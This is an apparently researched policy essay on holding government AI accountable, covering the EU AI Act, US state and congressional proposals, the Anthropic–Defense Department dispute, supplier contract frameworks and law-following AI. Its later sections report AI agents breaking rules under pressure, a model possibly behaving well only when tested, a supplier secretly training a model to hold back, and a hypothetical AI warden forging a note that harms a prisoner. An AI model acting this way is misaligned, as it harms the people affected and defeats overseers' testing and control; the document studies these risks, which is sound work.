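If a deployer has reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The deployer must tell people when it uses a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them, though separate rules apply to law enforcement. OMB dropped a similar duty in 2025.

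The most checkable rules in Article 26 are for police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face. They must request authorisation, before the search or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They don't need authorisation for a first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. They must document every use in the police file and report each year to the regulators. An auditor could compare the police files with the authorisations and find every documented search that lacks a required authorisation.

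Public bodies must also register their use of listed systems in an EU database, and may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*, entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The public therefore can't use the database to find the systems that police and border agencies run, even though mistakes in these areas can deprive people of their liberty.

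### Who can check a ministry

Market surveillance authorities normally deal with unsafe products, such as toys. Under the AI Act they can also request information from public bodies, inspect them and act against systems that break the rules, and public bodies must cooperate. This outside verification is the biggest difference from M-25-21, under which agencies report mainly to OMB.

When a ministry buys a chatbot, two authorities may share oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The ministry, as an outside customer, stays under its national regulator. Anyone investigating a failure might need evidence from both the supplier and the ministry, and therefore help from both authorities.

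Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents that the Act requires. Since the amendment, they must request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary and hand them over without undue delay. The European Union presents this as stronger cooperation, and the rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a ministry directly. But the change adds a step, and an equality body in a country that has not yet set up its market surveillance authority will have nobody to ask for documents under the Act.

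### Exclusions and later dates

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a contractor. If intelligence agencies and ordinary police both used a face-matching system, the Act would still cover the police work. The exemption for research and testing before launch does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a trial on real claimants would be harder to exempt than a pilot programme in the United States.

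The 2026 amendment moved most of the dates that matter to public bodies.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as those in benefits, employment and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in the EU's large shared IT systems, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) |

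The duty to register high-risk systems began on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not change that date. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027, so until then a ministry arguably does not have to register anything.

The European Union said the delay was mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the Act were not ready in time. These are good reasons to give more time to a company that needs a standard before it can build a compliant product. They are weaker reasons to delay a ministry's impact assessment, because a ministry doesn't need a technical standard to describe whom its system affects and how those people can complain.

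The delay also tests the claim that a statute makes any retreat from the rules public. The Commission proposed it, and the EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion in January 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun, and postponed them by 16 months. When OMB replaced M-24-10, its director could extend the deadline for US agencies with a signature, while the EU needed two institutions and a published law. The public had far more chance to object in Europe, but public bodies there still got the same 16 months as US agencies.

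Systems already in use when the duties begin have even longer to comply. In general, the Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A system counts as already in use if the provider first put its type and model on the market or into service before the duties began. In 2028, a ministry could therefore install new copies of a design that its supplier first sold in 2027, and wait until 2030 to comply.

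If a ministry in an EU country ran DWP's advances model, it could not use the Act's exception for low-risk systems, because the model profiles people. The Act's list covers evaluating a person's eligibility for benefits, and the ministry could still argue that spotting fraud in a request is different. If that argument failed, the ministry would have to assess the model's effects on claimants' rights, tell claimants about the model, register it, and assign oversight to somebody other than the current reviewers, who do not know that a model is involved. But because the model has been in service since May 2022, those duties could wait until August 2030 unless the ministry changed its design significantly. It is debatable whether retraining the model, as DWP decided to do, would count as such a change.

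### State laws on agencies' own AI

Several US states have passed laws on their own agencies' use of AI. Vermont has published an inventory of its AI tools, and Connecticut passed a law in 2023 that requires extra scrutiny of AI purchases, according to *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024). New York followed in December 2024 with the LOADinG Act, which covers automated decision-making in state government. The table compares the Connecticut law with the New York law as the governor first signed it.

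| Part of the rule | Connecticut, 2023 | New York, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | State agencies | State agencies and anyone acting for them |
| Trigger | Putting an AI system into use | Automated decision-making in public assistance, or with a material effect on people's rights, safety or welfare |
| Duty | Assess beforehand whether the system will discriminate unlawfully | Keep meaningful human review in operation, and assess the system's impact every two years |
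| Record | A yearly public inventory | An impact assessment, published and sent to the governor and legislative leaders |
| Verifier | The state's administrative services department | The agency itself, with the legislature as a reader |
| Consequence | No launch, if the agency's head concludes that the system will discriminate | An end to use, if the assessment finds biased outcomes |

New York's trigger suited a tool like the advances model better, because it covered any function related to delivering public assistance and, like Canada's directive, did not use the "principal basis" test. Connecticut has the better verifier, because a department other than the one using the system must keep checking for discrimination, though that department is also part of the executive. In both states the consequence depends on the agency's own finding, and an agency that wants to keep a system has a reason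 not to make that finding.

New York also shows that a statute can be weakened quickly. Its governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it, and an act of early 2025 cut the law back largely to a statewide inventory and the disclosure of tools for employment decisions. The legislature acted in public, but few people follow technical amendments to a two-month-old law.

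### Bills before Congress

Congress has so far left the safeguards themselves to OMB. Several bills that would change this were pending on 3 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act | Have NIST, the US standards institute, develop standards for agencies' and contractors' use of AI | Introduced |
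| Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act | Require a civil rights office, reporting to Congress on bias, in each agency whose algorithms could materially affect people's rights or opportunities | Introduced |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Combine over 20 bipartisan proposals, some of them on federal AI governance and procurement | Introduced |
| Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act | Stop the health department from testing a programme called WISeR, and similar prior-approval schemes, in traditional Medicare | Introduced |
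| SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act | Require the Small Business Administration to report yearly on its AI use and on how it can keep people involved in decisions | Passed the House on 23 June |

The only one of these bills to pass a chamber covers a single agency and calls for a report from it. The bias bill goes further by designating an office whose reports would go outside the executive branch, but the office would still be part of the agency it examines. The risk management bill could supply the criteria that OMB's vaguer practices lack, depending on what NIST wrote. The Medicare bill differs because its sponsors want Congress to rule on one particular programme.

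### Approval by Congress for each deployment

In the most dangerous fields, O'Keefe would make decisions about particular systems routine and require them before launch. The argument is that Congress cannot write general rules for choices it cannot foresee, and that judging claims about one finished system is much easier. An AI system's behavior depends on many design and testing decisions, most of which nobody can list in advance. Even a system designed to obey the law, which O'Keefe has also proposed, could exploit gaps in the law.

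O'Keefe illustrates this with the documents that AI companies write to shape their models' behaviour. These contain some firm prohibitions but also rely on the model having something like good character. A statute could hardly define good character, but senators already judge it in confirmation hearings by looking at what a nominee has done. If one system came to do most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

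The procedure would work as follows:

1. Congress names the "Protected Use Cases". O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. Congress bans AI in those uses unless a statute expressly allows it. The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for domestic law enforcement, has a similar structure.
3. Congress approves some classes in advance. One would be systems unlikely to threaten liberty, perhaps including "narrow" AI. Another would be all testing and development.
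4. An agency builds and tests a prototype with generous funding, and briefs the relevant committees as it goes.
5. The president submits a specific proposal. It describes the system, its safeguards and its test results, and says who may use it, for what purposes, and which later changes need no new approval.
6. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and votes on it as an ordinary bill. If the bill becomes law, the agency may deploy that system, and the ban remains for all others.

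Congress could attach an expiry date to its approval, require regular reports, or make the approval void if the agency neglected a safeguard. It could also approve a small deployment first and expand it later.

O'Keefe's example is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and records such as mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. Such a system would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could also use it against opponents and spare allies, and defendants rarely manage to show that a prosecution was selective. Because a remedy afterwards is so unlikely, O'Keefe wants controls in place beforehand.

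Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. The model is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated. The Justice Department would normally bring the criminal charges, and because prosecution is one of the proposed protected uses, it might have to charge its own staff, a difficulty O'Keefe does not address. The risk to suppliers may be the stronger deterrent, since a later administration could prosecute them.

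Congress would also need its own experts. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, modelled partly on the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding. It would have separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority. The office would run some evaluations itself and scrutinise those done by agencies and outside firms. It would also have staff with security clearances and secure computers for classified proposals, and members of Congress could try out prototypes there.

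This scheme has a much clearer trigger, record and verifier at launch than M-25-21 does. It is less definite about what happens afterwards. O'Keefe relies on Congress's general oversight powers and on whatever reporting each approval requires, so a system that drifted outside its permitted uses might go unnoticed for some time.

### Gridlock, expertise and state capacity

O'Keefe thinks the most compelling objection is that Congress is gridlocked and poorly equipped for technical questions. Steptoe's August 2026 list of AI bills supports this. It has well over a hundred bills, and the only one recorded as enacted concerns intimate images published without consent. O'Keefe concedes that the worry is reasonable and that a research office alone is unlikely to get Congress to act. But early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations, and today's Congress is still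 closely involved in major defence purchases. O'Keefe also thinks that automating the executive branch without stronger congressional oversight would be disastrous.

If Congress does nothing, the executive can deploy a system under a directive or no rule at all, but not under a default ban. With a ban in place, gridlock would therefore weaken the state before it weakened the safeguard. That is tolerable in domestic intelligence but would be much harder to justify for benefit payments, so O'Keefe keeps the list of protected uses short and would leave many agencies out entirely.

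Gridlock also makes approvals hard to withdraw. A president could veto a bill that revoked one, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. An expiry date avoids this problem, because the president has to come back for a new vote. Putting one in every approval would make sense, though O'Keefe suggests them mainly for particularly risky cases.

A frustrated administration might also seek one sweeping approval, such as for "AI for criminal investigations", in a must-pass spending bill. O'Keefe admits that one Congress cannot require later ones to approve only specific systems. The scheme's success would depend on members insisting on detail even when their own party's president wanted less.

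The objection about expertise is easier to answer, because much of the expertise can be hired. But a new AI system's record may consist mostly of tests that the agency designed, whereas a Senate committee can review decades of a nominee's career. The research office would have to run enough of its own tests to notice what the agency left out.

Lost state capacity is another serious drawback. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that government already lags behind the private sector in adopting AI, and a further approval stage could widen the gap. To address this, O'Keefe proposes funding prototypes generously and exempting systems that pose little danger. The exemption for narrow AI seems too broad, though. O'Keefe reasons that such systems are unlikely to displace civil servants on a destabilising scale, but a simple model that ranks people for investigation could direct police towards a government's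 opponents without replacing any officers.

Statutes also become outdated. Suppliers replace AI models within months, so an approval that names one model might be obsolete before the agency finishes training its staff. O'Keefe would let each approval list permitted changes, such as security fixes, and forbid others, such as adapting the system to a riskier use. A new underlying model is harder to classify. The agency might see it as routine maintenance, but it could behave differently from the system Congress examined.

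The EU handles some of this by delegation. Its legislature fixed the main duties and gave the Commission power to adjust certain details for five years at a time. Parliament or the Council can block an adjustment within three months, or take the power back. Delegation makes small corrections quicker, but the EU still had to amend the Act itself in 2026 because the dates were in the statute.

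## The case for conditions in suppliers' contracts

Statutes on government AI are still mostly missing or delayed, but agencies are already buying AI. Supporters of contract terms argue that buyers and sellers can set some of the missing rules without waiting for a legislature. A supplier can refuse to sell a model for certain uses, and an agency can require the documents, tests and logs that an audit needs as a condition of purchase.

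A supplier's restrictions on what a government may do are more contentious than a buyer's requests for documents, which few people object to. In 2026 such restrictions led to a dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### The terms each side wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the history of the dispute between Anthropic and the defence department. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At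 first, the department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

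On weapons, Anthropic objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it said that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Any manufacturer might make a statement about its product's reliability. But the point about the law is a view on what the government should be allowed to do, and the department's objections are stronger there.

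### The designation and the two court cases

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and could then exclude its products from sensitive systems. Hegseth said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that using the act would have meant the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

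Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the department's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal determination followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

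Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Interim decision | Blocked the government's actions, 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation, 8 April |
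| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department by 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The injunction of 26 March suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but it did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. The judge noted in the ruling, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the department could look for a vendor that would allow all lawful uses. The case was about whether the government had broken the law by going further.

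In August the same judge ruled that it had. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and the judge found no sign in the record that anyone had done so.

The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation in an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court based its September ruling on the broader wording of the 2018 law. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted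 in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. But the two courts disagree about the department's motive, and the statutes' different wording cannot explain that.

The 2018 designation remains in force. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request in their own brief, Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop,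 a defence technology news site. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why a vendor should not decide

Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and officials under an elected president apply them. The government argues that a company that adds its own limits substitutes its judgement for theirs, and voters can't remove its chief executive. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. People who like Anthropic's two restrictions might object to another supplier's. With the same power, a supplier could forbid the use of its model to enforce civil rights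 law or to defend an ally its owners disliked.

Suppliers' restrictions can also cause practical problems. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. A commander may not have time to call during an attack. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to that use. But military planners still have to allow for what a supplier might do in future.

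The department's technical worry is that a model's behaviour comes from training that outsiders cannot fully inspect. A supplier with strong moral views could train a later version to hold back on some tasks, and users might find out only when they needed it for those tasks. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument, reasoning that the department cannot keep using old versions for ever. The California court was less persuaded, because the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the record did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. That is a fair criticism of the record, though testers can only try the situations they think of.

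Together, these are good reasons to choose another supplier, which nobody disputed the department could do, but much weaker reasons to label the company a security risk. A company that planned to sabotage its model would have had more reason to sign the clause and hide its objections. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

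An "any lawful use" clause also leaves open which uses are allowed when the law is unclear. For a new kind of surveillance, the department's own lawyers may be the first to interpret the law, in memoranda that neither the supplier nor the public sees. The clause sets no limits beyond existing law, so it gives an auditor no additional criterion.

### A framework for suppliers

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* is a model policy for companies that sell AI to military, intelligence, police and similar bodies. A former Google DeepMind researcher wrote it with Google in mind, expecting the company's cloud division to exploit any loophole and the Pentagon to want no terms at all. No major cloud provider had adopted anything comparable when the researcher published it.

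It has two standards. The standard on force bars the company's AI from forming part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each engagement. An identifiable decision-maker must form an independent judgement. A system fails the standard if it produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly, even if somebody nominally approves each one. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt.

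The standard on profiling forbids using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people whom investigators have not already identified from specific facts. It covers data an agency has bought as well as data it has collected. Analysis of an individual requires a judge's approval if that person is a US citizen, a permanent resident or on US soil. The standard makes exceptions for areas of active armed conflict. A model like DWP's would probably fall outside the standard even if DWP had bought it, because the researcher exempts openly acknowledged data analysis for non-intelligence purposes.

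A review body of seven senior staff checks contracts against the standards. Four members come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with government, and one from outside AI research and engineering. The body normally has ten working days to review a sensitive contract before the company signs it, and can extend that by another ten. It cannot block a contract, and if it finds that one does not comply, the chief scientist or chief executive can still proceed after giving a written explanation. If the body stands by its finding, the override counts towards a total in a yearly report to the company's AI employees. At least six of the seven members must agree to send a finding to a board committee, or five if it concerns the use of force, but the committee does not have to act. The researcher's original plan included escalation to the board partly so that it could be dropped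 in negotiations.

The company would ask for the legal memoranda that justify the intended uses instead of accepting "all lawful use" on trust. It would show the memoranda to its top lawyer and to security-cleared members of the review body. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would then check compliance.

The researcher also restricts sensitive uses to deployments the company can monitor. Any use that might fall under either standard must run in the company's own cloud, or on the customer's premises with a permanent connection. The company must be able to suspend service within 72 hours of finding reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Customers with air-gapped systems, which have no outside connection, can have only narrow models for tasks such as translation, on licences that expire after 12 months. Before supplying these models, the company must remove their other abilities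 so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worthwhile.

Some of these terms would be much easier to check than others.

| Term | What a checker would examine | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses run only on monitored deployments | Contracts and deployment records | The review body and its staff |
| The company can suspend service in 72 hours | A timed trial | The company or the neutral auditor |
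| The government discloses its legal analysis | Whether the memoranda arrived and which uses they cover | Cleared members and the company's top lawyer |
| A person controls each use of force | Time per decision, recommendations per reviewer, case records | The neutral auditor, if the military opens its records |
| No profiling without prior facts about the person | Usage data and the agency's case files | The company for usage data, the neutral auditor for the files |
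| The yearly report counts overrides correctly | The review body's findings and the replies to them | The review body; other employees see only totals |

The company could check most of what concerns its own conduct. Checking whether the government keeps to the standards would fall largely to the neutral auditor, but the draft does not specify how often the auditor would look, how large a sample it would take or who would receive the results. The draft does let the company suspend the AI within 15 days if the customer restricts the company's monitoring or audit rights and does not restore access.

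The public would learn very little. A company lawyer would sit in on the review body's deliberations to make its findings privileged, so a plaintiff could not obtain them in a lawsuit. The researcher presents this as an advantage for companies. An appeals court recently upheld a $42 million verdict against a defence contractor over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, and a company might want proof of diligence that it can choose to produce or withhold. Companies may not agree without this protection. But the company that might be at fault would then control the evidence most useful to a court or a national audit office.

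Monitoring poses a harder problem, because it makes the framework enforceable but would also make a supply chain designation easier to defend. Anthropic won in California partly because it had no way to see, alter or shut down a deployed model. A company that followed the framework would keep the power to watch and suspend the most sensitive uses, which is close to what Michael feared. The researcher allows milder restrictions where immediate suspension would endanger personnel, but a military customer would still rely on the company to judge when that was the case.

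### The General Services Administration's clause

The government, as the buyer, also sets its own terms. In the autumn of 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the federal government's shared purchasing contracts, issued a standard clause for AI. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, while formal rulemaking continued. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA had made some changes that industry groups requested.

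*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) describes several of the duties. On request, contractors must supply documentation and testing methods on the administration's "unbiased AI principles". The government reserves the right to evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. GSA also clarified which information about the government's use of a system counts as protected data. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed asking whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record showed it. The final definition uses nearly the same criteria.

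Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the unbiased principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement on earlier drafts, but thought officials could still use its wording to push a political agenda on vendors. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the changes but still worried that parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the government market. Palantir had earlier asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

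The right to obtain testing methods is the most useful of these terms for an auditor, because a score means little without the method behind it, but it depends on an agency making the request. The phrases "reasonable efforts" and "ideological content" are as hard to audit as OMB's vaguer minimum practices. These duties cover how the model behaves and what happens to the government's data, but not what the government does with the model, which is what Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about.

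### What vendors disclose when governments ask

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an agency learns from vendors' documents. It examines the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions. The coalition is a network of more than 600 public-sector organisations, mostly American state and local governments. Vendors fill in the form voluntarily, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms.

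The researchers analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of them scored each form from 1 to 3 on four topics, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 forms got full marks on this topic. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". No performance results appeared in 21 forms, although 18 of those named a measure. No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare one product with another.

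The interviews help explain why. Many vendors treated the form as advertising, understandably, since the registry works as a catalogue for buyers. They also feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests. Others could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training. Some officials did not want the detail. One said they didn't care about the programming, only how the product would solve the problem.

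The sample is small and comes from one coalition, whose meetings the researchers regularly attended. The rubric measures how much a vendor disclosed but does not test whether the disclosures were true, so the results may make the forms look better than they are. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone. They suggest using the forms to start a conversation with the vendor and adding independent audits, pilots or tests of the system.

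A contract could remove some of these obstacles. A buyer can make disclosure a condition of the sale, specify the test and the dataset, and keep the answers confidential as far as public records law allows. But the buyer cannot make a vendor hand over information the vendor does not have. To get that information, the buyer would need matching terms in the vendor's contract with the company that made the underlying model, and a small city lacks the bargaining power to demand them.

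### The limits of a supplier's power

Anthropic relied on the department's promise to follow the two restrictions in its contracts. The California court found that the company could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see them. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out, or might have learned of it from a contractor or a newspaper.

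The department could also replace the company fairly quickly. As of September 2026, it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The government's original measures threatened to cost Anthropic billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Few suppliers could take that risk, and Henderson warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. If all the leading suppliers insisted on the same limits, the department could not simply switch to another. But a few companies would then be setting military policy together, and the objection that nobody elected them would be strongest.

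A company can also weaken or drop its commitments. The former DeepMind researcher wrote the framework's rules on advance notice because, in the researcher's view, Google had quietly gutted its 2018 AI principles. Under the framework, a company could still dissolve the review body if it told its AI employees 30 days in advance. People whom the police or the army had wrongly profiled would not be told, and they would usually have no right to enforce the contract's terms because they are not parties to it.

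Terms that the purchasing agency demands avoid several of these problems, because the agency knows how it uses the system and acts under a public mandate. But the agency may not want to investigate itself, and a right to inspect logs is useless if the agency never uses it. The contract would need to extend that right by name to an inspector general or the national audit office, and to require the supplier to keep the logs long enough for that body to inspect them.

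## The case for rules and records built into AI systems

An auditor's right to inspect logs is useful only if the AI system keeps them, and a supplier's restrictions last only as long as the agency remains a customer. Some researchers therefore want government AI systems to have built-in limits and to produce evidence that they have kept to them. Their main reason is that AI could replace officials who would refuse unlawful orders, which is also the reason O'Keefe gives for involving Congress. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that these refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

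Officials also have personal reasons to obey the law, such as the fear of a lawsuit. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, imagine a prison warden who makes an example of a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine. Losing the medicine permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it because the statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff would have acted on a forged note, and in some states the prisoner could not sue the state either.

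Congress could close this gap by letting people sue the government for what its AI does, as O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. But a lawsuit would come after the injury, so they would prefer a system that refuses to forge the note.

### What a law-following system would refuse

In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) define a law-following AI as one that refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For instance, an official could lawfully tell such a system to look for undeclared income, but it would not break into a claimant's bank account to find it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's team contrast this with an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever the benefit to the user outweighs the risk of getting caught.

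Earlier scholars mostly imagined engineers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues propose instead that AI systems read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, which leading models could already do with some reliability in 2025. The law would place duties on these systems without giving them any rights.

They have not settled which laws the AI system should follow. They put the constitution, the core of criminal law and basic tort law well ahead of niche rules, and think requiring obedience to every law might be too burdensome. They would also let the system take some legal risks, since nobody expects perfect compliance from people. This flexibility is sensible, but an auditor would need a statute or directive to list the laws and set a limit on acceptable risk.

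Cases where the law is uncertain are harder. A system that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a conclusion no court would accept and then act on it thousands of times. It could instead predict how a court would rule, as US federal judges do when a state's law is unclear. It would have to exclude improper influences from the prediction, such as the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a presidential pardon. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind the executive, so the system would have little to base a prediction on. It could ask a human lawyer about the hardest questions, though asking about every question would remove much of the benefit of automation.

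The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this power to the Justice Department. Suppose its lawyers approved a new form of domestic surveillance that most judges would reject. An AI system that had to accept their opinion would offer little protection against the government it was supposed to restrain, but one that could refuse would be overriding the legal view of an elected president. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the system should have to accept such opinions.

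They also worry that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following system with one ruling. To reduce that risk, they suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such disputes first.

### Testing for obedience to law

O'Keefe and colleagues would require an AI system to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before a government agency could deploy it in a sensitive role. They compare this to the rules that bar people with certain convictions from some government jobs.

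Such a test has to measure a system's behavior as well as its knowledge. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations of legal reasoning focused mainly on raw ability. It calls for tests of whether models use accepted methods of interpretation when they apply rules.

Recent tests of whether AI agents follow rules are discouraging. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents had to collect data from websites that prohibited automated collection. With neutral instructions, they complied with the prohibitions less than 5% of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) likewise reports that agents tended to prioritise finishing the task over obeying the law.

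Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a company. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and information about what happened to peers each caused large compliance failures. Putting the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, was not enough to make an agent comply. Specifying a penalty could make violations more likely, because the model then weighed the penalty against the benefit. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained a model predicted its behavior, so an agency would have to test the model directly.

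These experiments concern commercial tasks, and a website's terms are very different from the constitutional rules that matter most to O'Keefe and colleagues. None shows how a model would respond to an unlawful order from a minister or a general. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) covers EU law more broadly, using ordinary requests that do not ask for anything illegal, but it does not test work that takes several steps, and a government agent might take hundreds of steps on one case.

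A good score could also mislead, because test questions can leak into a model's training data and a model might behave well only during testing. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites a Spanish category of entities without legal personality as a legal precedent for law-following AI, but doubts that developers can make legal compliance last.

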